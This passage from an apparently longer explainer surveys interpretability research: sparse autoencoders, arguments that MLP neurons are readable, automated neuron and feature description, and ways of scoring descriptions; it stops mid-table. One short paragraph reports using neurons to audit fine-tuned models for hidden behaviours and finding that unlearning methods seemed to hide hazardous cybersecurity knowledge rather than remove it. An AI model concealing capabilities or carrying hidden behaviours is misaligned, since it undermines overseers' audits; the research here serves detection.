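Dictionaries also depend on factors unrelated to the model. One is the number of features, which researchers choose. In a small dictionary, one feature might cover kitchen equipment, while a larger dictionary might have separate features for kettles, pans and electric appliances. The SAE's training objective doesn't determine which size is correct. Training also starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can produce dictionaries that only partly match. If a feature disappears when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random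 start, its description may reflect the SAE more than the model.

Treating activations as sums of features is also difficult because the same activation can be split into features in more than one way. Suppose a model represents a kettle as the sum of "metal", "holds water" and "found in kitchens", and later layers can use any of these properties or recognise the whole combination. An SAE can rebuild the activation from one "kettle" feature or from three property features. The sparsity term favours the single feature, so the description includes "kettle" but omits the properties, even though the model uses them too.

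In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin makes the related complaint that SAEs reconstruct activations well but consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity. Claflin proposes that networks store two kinds of information in the same activations, which features are present and how they combine, and that ordinary SAEs are built for the first. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs can give plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random, untrained weights.

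SAEs remain popular partly because a translator rarely has to train one. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lists ready-made dictionaries for many open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had moved away from neurons after misreading the evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce.

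Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture that overloaded the later layers, along with weak tools for studying them. In that layer, 99–100% of the neurons become easy to interpret when the network has the same size and training data but uses architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted for other reasons. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This is evidence against the idea that small networks have to combine unrelated concepts in one neuron.

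The original example of superposition came from the same network. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, so the feature wasn't being stored there. Cammarata also doesn't know of a second published circuit with the right structure for superposition.

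Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition. Under this proposal, a neuron learns new patterns during training by building on those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who examined the neuron only after training would list "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated, even though "diy" connects them.

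This explains that neuron well, but as a general theory it needs a strict test, because people can find a chain between almost any two ideas (boat, river, bank, money). A chain that somebody proposes after seeing the finished neuron is weak evidence. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training are much better evidence, since the links should appear in them in the right order. Cammarata has watched neurons grow this way and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

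Rejecting superposition wouldn't by itself make neurons readable, either. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways for a neuron to respond to several things. In the simplest, with two neurons and two features, one feature raises both neurons, while the other raises the first neuron and lowers the second. The features' directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, yet the first neuron responds to both. Cammarata's case therefore depends less on the theory than on what people find when they look at neurons in current models.

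### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata estimated how many jobs each "neuron pole" does in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90% of poles do a single main job, though many also do related minor jobs. About 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata can't yet explain another 2–4%.

Poles exist because many current models use gated neurons. These take two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate and an "up" value, and combine them:

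activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. With a gate of 3 and an up value of −2, the activation is 2.86 × −2 = −5.7. With a gate of −4, SiLU gives −0.07, so the neuron is nearly off unless the up value is huge. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in the positive or negative direction, and Cammarata counts the two separately.

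That makes the 90% sound a little better than it is. If both poles of every neuron mattered and were independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those neurons could still have two different jobs, one at each pole.

The figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that fires strongly on the *Titanic* fires weakly on stories of other voyages, and on steam engines and other technology of the period. It has one job if only the strong activations count, but several related jobs, or a single job with a vaguer name, if the weak ones are included. Cammarata acknowledges this, and reports that about 97% of neurons in the small samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. He also found that some apparently unrelated jobs were errors in the tool. The *Titanic* neuron often fired because "boat"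 was about to come next, which the tool missed because it used only earlier text.

These were preliminary audits, and Cammarata asks readers to treat the numbers as a rough indication. The 1.7% and 90% figures, three years apart, come from different models, tools and definitions of success, so comparing them can't show how much more readable neurons have become.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and finds that neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations. But it studies AlexNet, an image model from 2012 that is older than InceptionV1. If Cammarata is right about the effect of architecture, we would expect neurons to do badly in AlexNet.

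### Switching off the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tests whether neurons are bad units. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might fire strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or it might be impossible to describe them precisely enough to predict their behavior. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

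When Tigges and colleagues switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If a neuron's weak activations have so little effect, a description can reasonably focus on the strong ones, which supports Cammarata's way of counting.

Bushnaq's method of converting loss into computing power gives a rough idea of how large a 2.9% increase in loss is. It uses the scaling curve from the Chinchilla models, on which loss has a floor of about 1.69 and the part above the floor is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.15. Suppose the original loss is 2.00. Pruning raises it to 2.058, so the part above the floor grows from 0.31 to 0.368, or by 19%. A model trained with about a third of the original computing power would have the same loss. This drop in performance is noticeable, but far smaller than the one Bushnaq described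 for a single SAE, even though the pruning applied to every layer.

To decide how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it in each context and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in each. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

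AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. According to its description, one neuron fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth inequality. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a vaguer description such as "something about money and politics" would also separate most passages about the 1% from random ones.

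The simulation test is harder. A model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers replace the real activations with these predictions. On average, the descriptions reversed 73% of the increase in loss that the best possible simulation could reverse. For example, suppose that switching off the neuron raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and that the best possible simulation would lower it to 2.002. Reversing 73% of that 0.008 difference would bring the loss down to about 2.004. The 73% figure covers only strong activations, so the descriptions remain largely untested on weak ones. Agents could also use the descriptions to write new text that made neurons activate more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

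testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which documents these results rest on. Researchers want to look inside models partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so success on familiar text isn't enough. The post suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, and puzzles whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should tell you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

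Goodfire has a commercial reason to say that networks are readable, but it had the same reason when it favoured SAEs. Its *understanding and steering llama 3* called them the most successful class of interpreter models so far. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, described breakthrough results in using them to resolve superposition. The commercial interest may therefore explain the company's optimism, but not its switch to neurons. It would be better to address either worry by having outsiders repeat the measurements.

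### How many neurons would a reader need?

One outsider has begun to do so. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number a reader would have to consider still grew:

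| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For the largest Gemma 3 model, describing each necessary neuron in one fifteen-word sentence would take 4.3 million words for a single token. The 15,000-word limit from the earlier counting argument allows only 1,000 such sentences. The full description would be too long to read even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

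inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves something out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues didn't prune it. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept to about 18%. If one instead ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit. The result is still sparse, though less strikingly so.

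The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly financial text will seem to be about finance, whatever it computes. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent specialisation in those models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on what the token is. It also hasn't tested Cammarata's 90% figure, but plans to do so in a separate labelling study.

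### What a neuron adds to the stream

Researchers turned away from neurons because of descriptions that mostly covered what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, instead examines what a neuron contributes when it fires. Every MLP neuron has one fixed output vector, w, and adds its activation times w to the residual stream. The neuron may fire in widely varying contexts, but it can only add or subtract a multiple of w.

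To put w into words, Shone and Dunlap use a tool called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, a largely AI-written explainer, describes the measurement behind it. One nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how the final layer moves in response, and averages over many positions and prompts. This gives a matrix J for that layer. If U is the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores, then

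token scores = UJw

and the highest scores show which words the neuron's output tends to promote.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this matters. It adds "John" on both a prompt about password cracking, where the tool is called John the Ripper, and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks as arbitrary as the cat-and-car neuron. An existing automatic description covers only when the neuron activates and doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so it adds −w, and a translator who read w would get the effect backwards.

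Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't directly confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it measures what neurons add rather than when they fire. For example, the John neuron counts as adding one concept, but predicting when it fires still requires knowing about both passwords and Gospels. The J-lens also describes everything in tokens, so it may miss contributions that don't correspond to any token.

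They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A translator can therefore use one definition of a phrase such as "adds John" for most layers, instead of defining it separately for each.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, although the need to change so many had suggested that no single neuron would be very informative about it. For the capital of France, some neurons might represent France, some capital cities and others Paris. A description of the fact would then be a list of readable contributions, though the list could be long.

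### Where superposition may remain

Some of the dispute disappears once we specify which part of the network is supposed to use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that well-trained models near full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that compression everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

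Overlap is also much harder to avoid in the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons that all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron had one clear function, their output vectors would have to overlap.

Linsefors also cites evidence from Goodfire. The weight-splitting method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* finds fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas superposition in the neurons would suggest more components than neurons. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it depends on the method finding all the components.

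If Linsefors is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons and SAEs can still be useful for describing the residual stream. The stream has no neurons of its own, and its individual numbers have no fixed meaning, so describing what it holds at a given token requires directions of some kind.

### Neurons or features for a given task

Neurons are now the better place to start for a question about one answer, such as why "stove" was more likely than "table". A translator can switch off a neuron and measure how the two probabilities change, without the reconstruction error an SAE introduces. Explanations that use neurons aren't necessarily longer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they use gradients to pick out the neurons that matter to a particular output. If switching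 off the chosen neurons doesn't change the gap between "stove" and "table", the translator has picked the wrong parts, or other parts can do the same work.

Features are the natural choice for describing what information the residual stream contains at some point. If a ready-made SAE exists, a translator can try it within minutes, then measure how much the model's performance drops when the SAE's output replaces the real stream. An important description should also hold when a different SAE is used. For example, if "kitchen equipment" appears in one SAE but has no counterpart in another trained on the same layer, it's safer to call it a way of summarising the activations than a part of the model.

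Some tasks don't require a complete dictionary or a survey of neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. Neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore the better choice for someone who has good labels and only needs to detect harmful text. Neurons are useful when there are no labels, or when a reader wants to know why a text was flagged. Neurons' output vectors also steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

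Neurons are particularly useful for comparing a model before and after further training, because each neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one, while the features of two separately trained SAEs don't pair up this way. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

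Some neurons really do have several jobs. A translator can describe each job separately, as *NeuronScope* (2026) does by sorting the texts that activate a neuron into clusters. In its example, a single neuron has one cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. The unit to describe is then a neuron in a certain kind of context, and the translator has to specify which kind.

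## Writing a description of one neuron or feature

Once a translator has picked a neuron or feature, it starts with the activations of that neuron or feature on every token the subject model has processed. The usual method is to collect passages where the activation is high and summarise what they have in common. A person can do this for one neuron in a few minutes. But a model may have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a dictionary may have millions of features, so researchers now leave most of the writing to another language model, called the explainer.

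### The procedure, with an invented feature

The procedure is much the same for neurons and features:

1. Run the subject model on a large collection of text and record the activation at every token.
2. Choose a few dozen short passages in which the neuron or feature fires.
3. Mark the tokens where it fires and show the passages to the explainer.
4. Ask for a short text covering what the marked tokens have in common.
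5. Try that text on new passages and revise it.

Suppose step 1 turns up these passages for an invented feature, with the firing words in italics:

| Passage | Activation |
|---|---|
| She filled the *kettle* and put it on the | 9.4 |
| The *kettle* began to whistle | 9.1 |
| He lifted the *kettle* off the hob | 8.7 |
| Tea came from a brass *samovar* | 6.0 |
| A *saucepan* of stock stood at the back | 4.2 |
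| The *radiator* ticked as it warmed up | 1.6 |
| She took a *hot-water bottle* to bed | 1.1 |

An explainer that sees only the top three passages will probably write "the word 'kettle' in kitchen scenes". That description fits all three, but it wouldn't lead a reader to expect the samovar. If the explainer sees all seven passages, it might write "things that hold hot liquid". If most of the passages it sees come from the bottom of the table, it might write the broader "household objects".

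To revise the descriptions, the translator runs new sentences through the model. Suppose the feature fires at 5.5 on a steaming canteen urn, and not at all on a jug of juice, a hot oven or police who "kettled" a crowd. The urn counts against the first description, and the jug and the oven count against the third. The translator keeps the second and adds to it, making it "things that hold hot liquid, most strongly kettles".

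Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, saw the same trade-off with real features. Using only the passages that activated a feature most strongly often gave concise, specific descriptions that missed much of what the feature responded to. Sampling evenly from ten bands of activation strength sometimes gave descriptions too broad to be useful. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off a neuron's weak activations does little harm, which is some reason to favour the strong passages when describing neurons.

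The collection of text matters too. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens. About 15% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 never fired, compared with only 5% when the passages were 1,024 tokens long. The explainer saw just 32 tokens of each passage, so its descriptions probably miss anything that depends on a longer context.

Different explainers can also disagree about the same feature. Neuronpedia lists three descriptions of one feature in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash described it as "scientific texts". GPT-5 described it as scientific jargon and acronyms, especially in molecular biology. o4-mini named a single protein complex, PRC2, and a chemical reaction it catalyzes. All three could fit the passage that activates the feature most strongly, but they imply very different activations on an article about volcanoes.

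### From image captions to millions of features

In 2022 Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, which wrote descriptions of neurons in image networks. It collected the image regions that activated a neuron most, then searched for a caption that was likely for those regions but unlikely for images in general. This helped it avoid descriptions that are true of nearly everything. Suppose "animal" has probability 0.10 for a neuron's regions and 0.05 for images in general, a ratio of 2, while "spotted dog" has 0.04 and 0.0004, a ratio of 100. MILAN would choose "spotted dog", even though "animal" is more likely for those regions.

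Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the idea to text. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and asked GPT-4 to describe each neuron from the excerpts that activated it most strongly. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. They scored each description by how well these predictions tracked the real values.

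OpenAI reported that descriptions of just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and that the average score was about 0.15. Most of the high-scoring neurons weren't very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did, though its scores improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing the activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions with the most confident scores.

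A low score could mean that the neuron has no short description, or that GPT-4 failed to find one. Later work suggests that the explainer was at least part of the problem. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (October 2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described every MLP neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated many drafts for each neuron and kept the one with the best score. They described positive and negative activations separately because the two can differ. For example, one neuron activates positively on mentions of the East Coast of the United States and negatively on texts about the Pacific Northwest.

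The drafts for another neuron show why it helps to write several. The passages that activated it most strongly included an English legal notice, some Russian about datasets and some Italian about black holes. One draft, about technical information and official documentation, scored 0.01. Another listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", and scored 0.86. It scored higher because the passages had the letters "ab" in common rather than a topic.

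Choi and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 drafts for each of 2,000 neurons, so that it would write better drafts from the start. On 100 neurons, the best of 25 drafts from this trained explainer had an average score of 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert. However, the expert wrote only about three drafts per neuron, and the scoring model had been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a scoring model that hadn't been trained on them, the gap was smaller, at 0.38 to 0.34. The explainer seems to have caught up with a careful person working quickly.

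Asking the explainer to reason first doesn't necessarily help. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, had it list interesting tokens and note what the examples shared before writing the description. Choi and colleagues tried something similar and got lower scores, perhaps because the drafts became less varied.

Transluce's descriptions cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $21,000 in all. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their pipeline, which EleutherAI had released in July 2024, would describe a million features for $200, or 0.02 cents each. They gave 40 passages per feature to Llama 3.1 70B and planned to filter out bad descriptions afterwards with cheap tests.

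### Describing the effect on the output

Everything so far describes what makes a neuron or feature fire. In 2023, OpenAI illustrated the limits of this with the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might lead later layers to predict a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. A description of its trigger would be the same in both cases.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the explainer evidence about the output instead. Their cheaper method takes the vector v that the feature adds to the model and multiplies it by U, the output matrix in the J-lens formula:

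token scores = Uv

This leaves out some rescaling and, without the J, treats the vector as if it reached the end of the network unchanged. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The second method forces the feature to a high activation while the model reads 32 random passages, then finds the tokens whose scores change most on average. This takes longer but includes the effects of the later layers.

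In one example, the passages that activate a feature are mostly about competition in business, and turning the feature up makes the model produce words about war. A description based on only one of these observations would mislead a reader, but together they suggest that the feature supports phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test how well descriptions captured a feature's effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed a language model three sets of generated text, only one of them produced with the feature turned up, and asked which one fitted the description. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. For features of Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, descriptions based on activating passages led to the right choice 49% of the time, and descriptions from the two output-based methods did so 57% and 55% of the time. The passage-based descriptions were generally better for predicting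 what activates a feature. Giving the explainer both kinds of raw evidence usually worked best overall, while asking a model to merge the finished descriptions worked less well.

### Reading a feature from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret features from weights, without a text collection or an explainer. They compare the weights that detect a feature in the stream with the vectors of all the input tokens to list words likely to switch the feature on. They then compare the feature's direction with the output matrix to find the words it promotes. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the promoted words include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and a reader can describe the feature from these without help.

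Most lists aren't so clear. Liu and Deng counted a feature as coherent if its top ten tokens were similar in both spelling and the model's representation, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models passed. That share depends on cut-offs Liu and Deng chose by inspection, and the spelling test is strict. A feature that promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" would probably fail it, although "holiday destinations" describes the feature well.

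In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features respond to a coherent set of words, but hardly any promote one. By the final layer, more than half promote one. A translator working on that model should therefore begin descriptions of early features with the trigger and descriptions of late features with the effect.

Liu and Deng also switched features off to test the effects predicted from the weights. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a coherent feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable incoherent one did. This shows that later layers don't usually cancel the effect, though features chosen for their concentrated effect on a few tokens ought to do well on this test.

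Some features may never yield a sensible list of words. For example, a feature can change which earlier tokens the next attention layer attends to without matching any input or output token. An accurate description of such a feature would have to explain how it moves information, and a word list would only distract from that.

### Agents that test their own descriptions

In the invented example, the useful information came from trying new sentences. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this with an agent built on GPT-5. The agent reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four descriptions. For each description, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, runs it through the subject model and checks the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the description, or tries another sentence, until it has settled all four or run out of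 turns.

Neuronpedia's description of one feature in Qwen3-4B covered English negative contractions with "n't". The feature stayed off when the agent tried "won't" and "don't", but it fires on the ending of "can't". Another feature, in Gemma-2-2B, fires on locks in computer code, which programmers use to stop two processes from changing the same data at once. The agent confirmed this in several programming languages, then checked that a sentence about turning the lock on a door didn't activate the feature.

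Han and colleagues measured how often text written from a description fired the feature. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 0.75 for Neuronpedia's descriptions and 0.97 for the agent's. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, the rates were 0.12 and 0.67. These figures come from only ten features per layer, and the agent practises this same task while it works. The gains were smaller when the task was to predict activations on existing text, and in one layer there was no gain.

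A newer agent writes three texts for each feature, describing what triggers it, what effect it has and how the two are connected. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared the agent with *SAGE* on 100 features. Its trigger descriptions scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE*'s. Its effect descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for those from the second of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' methods.

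The agent can also find triggers without a text collection. It puts every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and records which ones activate the feature. For a single feature, this takes about an eighth of the computation of the usual pass through a collection. It can find triggers that the stored examples lack, though descriptions that started from stored examples were slightly better.

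Liu and colleagues then looked at 215 features with good descriptions of both the trigger and the effect. The two had the same meaning in 29% of the features and different but related meanings in 64%, as with a feature that fires on tourism and promotes the names of places to visit. The agent found no connection in the remaining 7%, which include a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". If these proportions hold more widely, a label that covers only the trigger will usually leave out something a reader needs.

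With all this testing, the agent uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, so describing one small dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 12 billion. For now it makes more sense to describe every feature with a method that uses fewer tokens and save the agents for features that matter to a particular question.

### Training a model to read the vector

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, skip the evidence about behaviour and train a model to turn the feature's vector straight into words. The model reads a fixed prompt asking for an explanation. Partway through the network, the researchers add the feature's vector to the stream at several positions in that prompt:

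h(new) = h(old) + 0.2 × n × v

Here v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and n is the average length of the stream vectors at those positions. If n is 100, the added vector has length 20. The later layers then produce a description, and training adjusts only those layers and the output stage. The verbalizers introduced earlier instead explain a whole activation at one token of one text.

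Meng and colleagues trained their models on up to 48,000 features with descriptions from Neuronpedia, after filtering out the doubtful ones. They tested their best model, based on Gemma 3 27B, on features it hadn't seen. Its descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% and 56.1% of features in two broad samples, and for 80.5% in a sample of features that the dictionary's training favours. Without the training, the same model's descriptions agreed less than 3% of the time. Training on 1,500 examples raised agreement in the first broad sample to 36.4%, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability and needed to learn how to use it. Agreement fell in later layers, to about 27% in layer 53.

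The references come from explainers that read activating passages, so the trained model can learn the explainers' mistakes, and a description that matches its reference may still be wrong. A mismatch isn't always an error either. For one feature, Neuronpedia gives "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", the word that activates the feature most strongly in passage after passage.

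The model can also describe combinations of features. When Meng and colleagues added a feature for love and enthusiasm to one for coffee, it produced "love of coffee". These are selected examples, but they are some evidence that the model uses the vector and hasn't just learned which descriptions are common.

### How descriptions go wrong

The invented feature can illustrate the usual faults. Suppose that turning it up makes the model more likely to write "boil" and "steam".

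| Fault | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "household objects" | the feature stays off in new sentences about lamps and sofas |
| Too narrow | "the word 'kettle'" | the feature fires on urns and samovars |
| Trigger without effect | "things that hold hot liquid" | a reader couldn't predict "boil" and "steam" |
| One sentence for several roles | "objects on tables", if the feature also fired on chess clocks | the firing passages fall into unrelated groups, and most objects on tables have no effect |

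Excessive breadth is the easiest fault to miss in a description, because a broad description fits every passage the explainer saw. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) discusses a neuron from the OpenAI project that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" still got a high score. Suppose a collection contains "stop" 1,000 times, 50 of them in one of those phrases. The description correctly predicts that the neuron fires on those 50 and wrongly predicts that it fires on the other 950, but a test that uses mostly firing passages will include few of the 950. A translator has to test near misses such as "the bus stop" to expose the fault. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

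A description can also be plausible but wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that was described as responding to third-person singular verbs but did not fire on text written to match that description. The feature responds to "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the description fit the word, but the feature does not respond to such verbs in general.

People tend to notice that a description is too narrow later, when they use it. Choi and colleagues found that neurons labelled "bible" were also active on text unrelated to the Bible. Their explainer was given only the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and they note that the behaviour a researcher wants to understand sometimes depends on weaker activations.

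A one-sentence description of a neuron with several roles is almost certain to be bad, because the explainer must either choose one role or find a phrase vague enough to cover them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that takes 1,000 passages that strongly activate a neuron, sorts them into five groups by meaning and describes each group. With this method, a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning turned out to have at least three: quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an".

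Describing a neuron with five sentences creates a different risk, because one of them may fit by luck. PRISM tested neurons with descriptions that belonged to other neurons and kept the best score out of five. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the wrong descriptions still scored 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the right ones. It is safer to require separate evidence for each role and to merge groups whose descriptions are nearly the same.

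Sometimes rewriting a description won't help because the feature itself is the problem. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three experts diagnose a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9b. Their results classed 45% to 51% of the features as well explained and 43% to 46% as firing on no coherent pattern. Each expert fully classified only about 100 features by hand, and software that proved much less reliable extended those judgements to the rest, so the percentages are rough. But all three experts found far more problems with the features than with the explainers.

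An expert found a problem by comparing two features that each had an accurate description. The first fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second fires on "state". But the first feature doesn't fire on "state", an exception that readers of its description wouldn't expect.

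## Testing whether a description is right

A translator can check a description against text that the explainer never saw. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, called the scorer, which reads the description and tries to work out when the neuron or feature fires. Five tests are common:

| Test | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the scorer predicts the activation at every token | false alarms on things that are rare in the test passages |
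| Detection | the scorer picks out the passages that fire the feature | a description with the right topic but the wrong word |
| Fuzzing | the scorer sees passages with some words marked, and says whether the marked words fit the description | a description with the right word but the wrong context |
| Generation | a model writes new text that fits the description, and researchers check whether the feature fires | anything else that fires the feature |
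| Intervention | researchers switch the feature off or turn it up, and check whether the output changes as described | what makes the feature fire |

The simulation score, which OpenAI used for descriptions written by GPT-4, is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and near 0 if they are unrelated. Take the sentence "She filled the kettle and wiped the table", with one token per word, and suppose a feature fires only on "kettle", at 9.4. A scorer given the description "things that hold hot liquid" might predict 8 for "kettle" and 0 for everything else. The correlation is 1, because correlation ignores scale. A scorer given "kitchen objects" might predict 8 for both "kettle" and "table", which lowers the correlation to 0.65.

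Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing because simulation costs at least five times as much. They recommend using both, because each can catch errors the other misses. Suppose a feature fires on "kettle" only in recipes. The description "the word 'kettle'" could do well on fuzzing, because the marked word in every firing passage is "kettle". It would do worse on detection if the test included detective stories that mention kettles.

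To test a feature's effect on the output, Paulo and colleagues turn the feature up while the subject model generates text. They measure how much the new text raises the probability that the scorer assigns to the description. They compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe. In Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. One of them made the model produce words about reputation, but its triggers had no simple description. A low score on the other tests may therefore mean that the translator described the feature's triggers when it should have described its effect on the output.

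*Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a simpler version, in which a judge rates how well the altered output matches the description. It takes this measure from *FADE* (2025), which combines four measures of a description. *FADE* reports that methods relying on a single measure, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading results.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Recall and precision distinguish these faults. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that fit the description. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that make the feature fire. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets. The test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

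| Description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
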